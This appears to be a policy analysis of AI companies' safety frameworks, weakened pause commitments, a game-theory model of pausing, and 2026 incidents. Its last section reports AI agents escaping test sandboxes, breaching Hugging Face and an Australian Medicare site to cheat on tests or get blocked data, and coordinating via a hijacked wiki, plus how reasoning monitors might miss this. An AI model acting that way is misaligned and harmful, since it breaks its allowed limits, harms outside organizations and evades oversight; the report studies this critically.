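*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) relies less on reviewers' impressions. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and deciding who is responsible. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for moderate coverage and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

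Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The criterion on risk tolerance shows why the scores are so low. A risk tolerance is the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, and a complete one states both how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. For example, a company might promise to keep the chance that its model contributes to a thousand deaths below one in a million per year. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. It scored 10% on this criterion, and no company scored higher.

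All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in November 2026 show the downside of not having such a promise.

Aviation had decades to develop its rules, while frontier AI is only a few years old, and Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Companies do not yet know how to prove that a superhuman system is aligned, but they could close much of that gap without any scientific discovery, through steps such as appointing a risk officer and commissioning an audit.

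Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and disclose that it had helped G42 write its framework, which placed third. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether this connection affected the result. SaferAI had also rated companies on 65 criteria in July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even the companies promoting safety were far from having strong practices. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The percentages given here are for older documents, including the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced in February.

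### Compliance with the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later.

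*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores 16 companies on them. A company got a point wherever documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

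OpenAI scored 83.3%, or 25 of 30 points. Anthropic had 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53%.

Some of these points were easy to get. Companies did best on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions undermined the same goal. For example, Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

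Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the individual company scores it reports fit 17%. The low scores are one of the most important results for AGI, but also one of the hardest to interpret, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The researchers argue that some companies published useful information about their security, so others could probably say more without helping attackers.

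### Why the scores differ

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (an A is 4.0) | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks only | Wang and colleagues, White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |

OpenAI scored lower in the second study because the two studies applied different standards, not because it had become less safe. Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether a company had done anything that satisfied a loosely worded promise, while Stelling and colleagues checked whether its framework would satisfy a demanding risk manager. A company that rewards people for reporting security flaws gets a point for that in the first study, but it could still lose marks in the second for failing to specify how secure its most dangerous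 models must be.

Meta's rank depends on what the graders counted. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described threats and monitoring in more detail and used fewer vague phrases. The Institute's reviewers also considered research, model documentation and each company's record, and these favored Google DeepMind.

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three assessments, though not in the same order. The Institute's reviewers and Stelling and colleagues both found too few measurable thresholds, too little independent checking and unclear authority to stop. These two assessments are not fully independent, because the Institute took its safety framework indicators and much of the evidence for them from SaferAI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions a separate assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI,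 Google and Meta by UC Berkeley in April 2026, which also called for stronger documentation and controls.

### Limits of the Index, and Mistral's reply

Some of the grades are hard to explain because reviewers choose their own weights. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026. Between those dates, the company dropped its unilateral pause commitment, a change that one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Perhaps most of the panel thought the new framework's extra detail outweighed the weaker promise. Outsiders can't check this because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

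The panel may also have treated companies unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

The Institute wants binding rules for the companies it grades. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025). One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to endorse that. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the Institute's survey. But if the reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, these two together would make up only about 3% of the overall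 score.

Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, a machine learning professor and founder of Evitable, called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Reviewers with these views may grade more harshly than others. The finding that thresholds and audits are missing is harder to attribute to bias, because anyone can check the frameworks for them.

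Mistral, which came last, responded that the Index does not suit how it develops AI, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is fair for some indicators, since Mistral cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer or stop its owner from removing the safeguards. But it could still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. It also has more reason than its competitors to test a model thoroughly before release, because it cannot take the model back. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both got more than twice Mistral's score.

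### Unreadiness or secrecy

A low grade can mean that a company has not prepared or that it has not disclosed its preparations. The Institute admits that it often cannot tell which. It could not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

Secrecy is probably a bigger reason for low grades among the companies at the bottom of the table than among those at the top. DeepSeek did not answer the survey and has published no safety framework, so the reviewers had little to judge. Chinese companies also make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because Chinese law already requires them to register their algorithms and assess security before release. The Institute explained these rules to its reviewers to make the comparison fairer. But China had no binding national rules specifically on the risks of frontier AI, so complying with Chinese law would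 not show that a company was ready for AGI.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's D+ in existential safety, because both publish more than most of their competitors and would gain from showing that they had a credible plan. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, reached a conclusion similar to the outside panel's from different evidence. He has said publicly that the company does not yet have a credible plan for systems well beyond human ability.

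On some criteria, a company fails if it keeps its answer private. If only its executives know the threshold at which they will stop, they can raise it without anyone outside noticing. This is largely why Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that focus on practices they believe companies should document publicly.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee good practice either. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. An early draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version, published in August. Someone who read only that version could tell that it was vague, but not that xAI had already released a model that exceeded its earlier limits.

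## What happened to safety commitments when they became costly

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened that promise by the summer of 2026, and some had made it depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic gave up the most because its original promise was the strongest. In the month it did so, however, it also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused terms that would have broken a different promise. What a company stands to lose therefore doesn't alone explain which commitments last. It also matters whether the company thinks keeping a commitment achieves anything while its competitors continue developing their models.

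### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

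This commitment to pause was unilateral because it did not depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic chose the required safeguards to keep risk at an acceptable level. But the company had described only the lower AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in detail, so it had promised to meet standards for ASL-4 and above that it had left largely undefined.

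Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times in less than three years. The table is based on the change log in the July 2026 edition and leaves out one minor revision.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause training if it could not meet the required safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept that promise, but allowed six months of improvements between full tests instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently now led to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards |
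| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the unilateral promise and made delays depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that it may consider pausing in other cases |
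| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research |

Most of the early changes look reasonable individually. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well, which is believable. The May 2025 change is harder to judge because Anthropic lowered the standard just as it had to meet it, in the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, which may be right.

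Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold of two years' progress in one year. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

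Neither promise clearly applied in late 2026. Anthropic said it had passed the threshold, but its best public model was only slightly ahead of OpenAI's, so it would have struggled to find clear evidence that nobody else was close. A single careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic has promised least in what is probably the most dangerous case, a close race that includes a careless company.

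The July edition adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it only to considering a pause. In the same edition, Anthropic decided that a model has not crossed the research threshold if AI merely keeps progress from slowing down. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, but AI keeps it at full speed, then AI has doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

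Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the old promise. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and says it will admit there when a model poses significant risk. If Anthropic justifies a decision to go ahead largely by the danger that other companies' models already pose, its board and the trust must approve the decision. Anthropic first promised to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. Since July it has guaranteed them to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions.

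### Anthropic's reasons

On the day it published version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had made the change because capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more capable models exist by the time they end.

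Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. It wrote that governments had instead moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

Finally, a single company may be unable to build the safeguards that the higher levels call for. RAND, a research organization, described a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers. It judged that nobody could meet the standard at the time, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

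The ambiguity of the tests is the weakest of these reasons. By its own account, Anthropic had adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases, and it could have continued to do so. The problem of impossible safeguards is more serious, because a company that promises to pause until it meets a standard nobody can meet has promised to stop indefinitely. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than keeping it on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so leniently that Anthropic would easily comply, an option the company noted would have defeated the purpose.

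Still, a promise to pause is only useful when models become more dangerous than their developer can handle, and Anthropic expected that situation when it withdrew its promise. It acknowledged that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind less careful companies, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the promise.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI committed to releasing only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards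 "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

The promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because it would let outsiders know when OpenAI used the clause. The other conditions are easier to meet than they look. If a competitor's model refused 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own refusal rate fall from 99% to 60% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because anyone who wanted dangerous help could already get it from the competitor. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

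Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make its mandatory disinformation testing voluntary. OpenAI's written policy still required it to halt development of a model that crossed a "Critical" threshold.

Google DeepMind's commitment to pause included an alternative from the start. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, said that if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other protective steps. In 2025 the company added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A Future of Life Institute reviewer concluded that Google had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments.

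Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise no longer applies once another company has released a model with the same dangerous ability. The Institute's reviewers found that Meta had since retreated further, and faulted its newer framework for not disclosing thresholds and for covering a narrower range of risks. They saw the same dependence on competitors at all the developers, writing that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

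### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI's best-known promise of resources was for its Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company said it would spend, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" on learning to control superintelligence. The promise covered only computing power secured by that month, though many people remember it as a fifth of OpenAI's total. If the total had doubled every year, the July 2023 amount would have been a sixteenth of it after four years, and the promised share would have been 1.25% of it.

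The team reportedly did not receive even this. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had announced no schedule for providing the computing power, so outsiders could not tell that the company was behind until people left and talked.

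Anthropic defended ending its pause commitment on the grounds that a lone pause may achieve little if other companies continue. OpenAI can't defend this lapse the same way, because a discovery about alignment can be useful whatever other companies do. The lapse more likely happened because OpenAI could not use any chips it gave to Superalignment for its products or its next model.

### The Pentagon's terms

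Anthropic kept a costly commitment in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model. The company would not allow the model to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and according to the Future of Life Institute, it forfeited its contract, worth up to $200 million, by refusing the demand. The government also labeled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its sales to defense contractors.

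Anthropic refused to give in to the Pentagon, even though its own argument against pausing unilaterally would have justified doing so. The Pentagon could buy from a competitor that set fewer limits, and the military might then end up with a less careful supplier.

One explanation is that Anthropic saw these limits as rules about its own participation, whatever anyone else did, but saw the pause as a way to reduce total risk. Another is that the contract was small for a company that later expected a stock market value above a trillion dollars, whereas it could have lost almost everything by falling behind in AI. Both may be true. The episode shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for a principle, but is weak evidence of whether it would give up its position at the frontier.

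The commitment is also narrow. A later news report linked Anthropic's technology to a strike in the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. When interviewers pressed Dario Amodei about it, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company can refuse to sign a contract, but it will find it hard to enforce the limits in a signed contract if it cannot see how the customer uses its model.

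In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes does not. The record of February 2026 fits Mowshowitz's description better.

### Why pausing alone can lose

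A simple game illustrates the argument for conditional promises. Two companies each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company, with Company A's result first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and B can reason in the same way. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

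A verified agreement can change the result. Suppose both companies pledge to pause and let inspectors check. A company that keeps the pledge gets 3. If it cheats and the inspectors miss it, it gets 4. If they catch it, the other company resumes work and both get 2. Call the chance that cheating goes undetected *q*. The cheater can then expect

4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*.

The pledge holds if *q*, the chance that cheating goes undetected, is below one half, because a cheater then expects less than the 3 it would get by being honest. For example, a cheater expects 2.6 when *q* is 30% and 3.4 when *q* is 70%, so the agreement will probably collapse in the second case.

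The first table leaves out the possibility that racing ends in a catastrophe that hurts both companies. Suppose that when both continue, this risk lowers each company's payoff from 2 to −1. If B continues, A now gets −1 by continuing and 0 by pausing, so a company that believes these numbers should pause even if its competitor doesn't. But A would still prefer to continue while B pauses, because it would then get 4. Each company may therefore hold out in the hope that the other pauses.

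This result assumes that the danger disappears when one of the two companies stops. Anthropic assumes something closer to the opposite, that a careless competitor can cause the catastrophe by itself. We can represent this by subtracting the same 3 points from both companies when only one continues, which gives the lone pauser −3 and its competitor 1. If B continues, A still does worse by pausing (−3) than by continuing (−1). But if B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and only 1 by continuing, so neither company has any reason to break a joint pause. A promise to pause if the other does would then match each company's interests, and the main obstacle would be convincing each other of that.

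Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far the danger falls when one company stops. It would fall little if the others were only weeks behind and working independently, but it could fall considerably if the leader stopped and the others had been following its methods or trying to keep up with it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". That weakens Anthropic's case, because if the leader's racing speeds up the other companies, its stopping should slow them at least somewhat.

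### The conditional offers of 2026

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made the first of the year's offers. At Davos in January, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to a newsletter quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

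In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. If systems existed to verify what other companies were doing, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Lawfare stressed that it was unusual for a market leader to say it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products. But Anthropic said only what it expected to do, which is weaker than a promise. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control, because well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree.

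OpenAI offered less. The same month, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could slow development "when needed", but they did not commit OpenAI to pausing under any conditions.

Hassabis made a more definite proposal in July, described in Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body and wanted developers to share new models with it 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown.

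| Offer | What would trigger a pause | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Willingness of all other big companies | Not defined, beyond giving regulation and society time | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, June | Verifiable pauses by others near the frontier; no level of danger specified | Not defined | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, June | "When needed" | Safety, alignment and society's resilience keeping pace; no measure given | An international organization, still to be created |
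| Hassabis, July | Major risks found before a launch | Not defined | A US standards body, still to be created |

These gaps could prevent a pause even among companies that sincerely want one. If Anthropic finds that its newest model deceives its testers, but OpenAI finds no such problem in its own model, OpenAI can reasonably say that the problem is Anthropic's unless they have agreed on what triggers a pause. If both companies instead stop until alignment has caught up, they need an agreed way to measure that. Otherwise, the company most eager to restart will probably be the one to announce that alignment has caught up. The companies would also have to agree on what to stop. A developer could halt its largest training run but keep using its existing models to improve its research methods, and then resume far ahead of where it stopped.

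The offers also depend on checks that hardly exist yet. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's rate of progress only within a wide range, and inspectors would find it harder to measure progress at a company that wanted to hide it. A secret training run might be easier to detect, because a large one needs many chips and a lot of electricity. An agreement limited to large training runs might therefore meet the game's condition on cheating, but an agreement to slow research in general probably would not.

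### Whether a conditional promise is still a promise

Critics argue that these conditions leave the promise empty. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the old policy with leading Anthropic to build better safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks. But he writes that Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". He expects the company to instead make arguments it finds reasonable and decide that the benefits exceed the risks. He adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

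The Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to moving first. If every company promises to stop only after the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone stopping. Governments, employees and competitors have also seen Anthropic withdraw its central commitment before it applied, so they have reason to doubt the next one. Trust is especially important for conditional promises, because each company has to believe that the others will keep theirs.

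The companies answer that a lone pause would give the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise does not depend on what competitors do, but it depends entirely on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, who have built the company on the belief that safe AI is possible.

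The companies' argument is strong against an open-ended promise to stop alone, but much weaker against a short pause, which delays a leader by a few weeks and need not lose it the lead. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone to join it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that the game undervalues short pauses by assigning no payoff to a company that pauses alone.

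A company could therefore promise something between the old commitment and the new ones. If its safeguards fell behind, it could stop for a fixed period, perhaps sixty days, without waiting for another company to stop first. It would explain why to governments and competitors, and resume only if nobody joined it. Outsiders could easily check whether it had kept such a promise. None of the four companies has made one. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That would be an obvious place to define what triggers a pause, when it ends and who judges.

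## Incidents and pauses in 2026

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organizations' systems without being told to. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government website. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. After learning of the Australian breach, the company took at least ten days to tell anyone there. Both developers later halted some of their work, though in most cases no published rule clearly required it.

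### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, on computers that were supposed to have no open access to the internet. It had switched off the safeguards in its customers' versions, because testers can't measure the full abilities of a model that refuses dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet anyway and looked for answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

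The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but expected the grading program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

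OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

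The advice of June 27 is more understandable than it looks, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Staff can learn little from an alarm unless they know which activity the test allows. A simple rule would have helped, such as stopping any run in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage also did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although other staff had seen some of it weeks before. OpenAI had detected the problem several times, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not have all the information.

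OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have prevented the attack. They read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and OpenAI used them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying the attack. Still, the reason for switching off other safeguards does not apply to monitoring, which does not make a model worse at the test.

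Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to Dubach's blog summary of the company's timeline. On July 16, still not knowing who was responsible, it published a notice saying that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (*The Record*, "OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say"). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, after another internal alert.

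OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent about three days moving from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems, but it may be too slow for a more capable model.

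The new monitoring also depends on models continuing to write out what they intend. In July they did so openly, and one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers it later dismissed, warned in 2026 that developers were losing the ability to monitor their models. If they are right, OpenAI's main fix will become less reliable as its models improve.

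### Medicare, a German wiki and Anthropic's cases

On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for statistics on medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, after the site blocked its access to some of the data. The agent read non-public files and wrote others to the server. The site held aggregate statistics, not patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "very serious", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

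OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while searching old records for cases like the Hugging Face one. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. The agency that runs the site took five more days to inform the national cyber security center. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23 in New York and said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

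Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was against executives. When OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, it also called for more transparency about such events (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

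Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that these evaluations went back to April. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents accessing outside systems without authorization. The table omits these cases because the article gives no dates for them. A dash in the table means the accounts named here give no date.

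| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | OpenAI and the wiki | Anthropic and three organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 18 | Earlier in 2026 | From April |
| Company's discovery | July 20; early signs in late May | August | Weeks before the press report, according to staff | – |
| Notice to those affected | July 20 | September 10 | – | – |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 23, by the prime minister | September 5, after the press report | July 30 |
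| Corrective step | Stopped using the main model involved by July 25; extended monitoring | Monitors training in real time; now gives notice before it has all the facts | Called for more transparency | Halted external cyber evaluations; paused some training environments |
| Days from discovery to notice | 0 | 10 to 40 | – | – |
| Days from event to notice | 9 | 84 | – | – |
| Days from event to public disclosure | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | 97 | – | About 90 to 120 for the earliest |

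OpenAI was quickest to tell the public when it had the least to gain from silence. Hugging Face had already published its notice, gone to the police, and had evidence pointing to OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. OpenAI took weeks to disclose the Medicare breach, which nobody in Australia had noticed. It may have needed longer to reconstruct an event two months old, but that explanation fits the wiki case less well if, as the employees said, staff had known about it for weeks.

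### Kwon's testimony in Australia

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Sam Altman had declined to appear. "Our response here was not good enough," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

He testified that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Waiting for the facts could explain the delay, and seeing the breach as technical could explain why OpenAI didn't call a minister, but neither explains why it used a public mailbox.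 A company with a prepared procedure would already have known whom to contact at a national government.

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have found the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting something it could probably have hidden. The episode also shows how much governments depend on companies to report their own incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and that it now notifies those affected even when it does not fully understand what happened.

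His one example of the new practice was from the week before, when OpenAI had told the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another hack. That is much better than 84 days. But the notice came just after the prime minister had complained in public, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI will behave when it isn't under public scrutiny.

The cases with a public timeline may not be typical. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of records dating back to November 2025. The search used around 7,000 specialized chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. Kwon also said that OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power used for alignment, to a "low double-digit percentage". He did not define what counts as alignment work, so the figure is hard to compare with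 OpenAI's old promise to Superalignment.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." That is reassuring, but outsiders have only Anthropic's own account of how thorough the search was.

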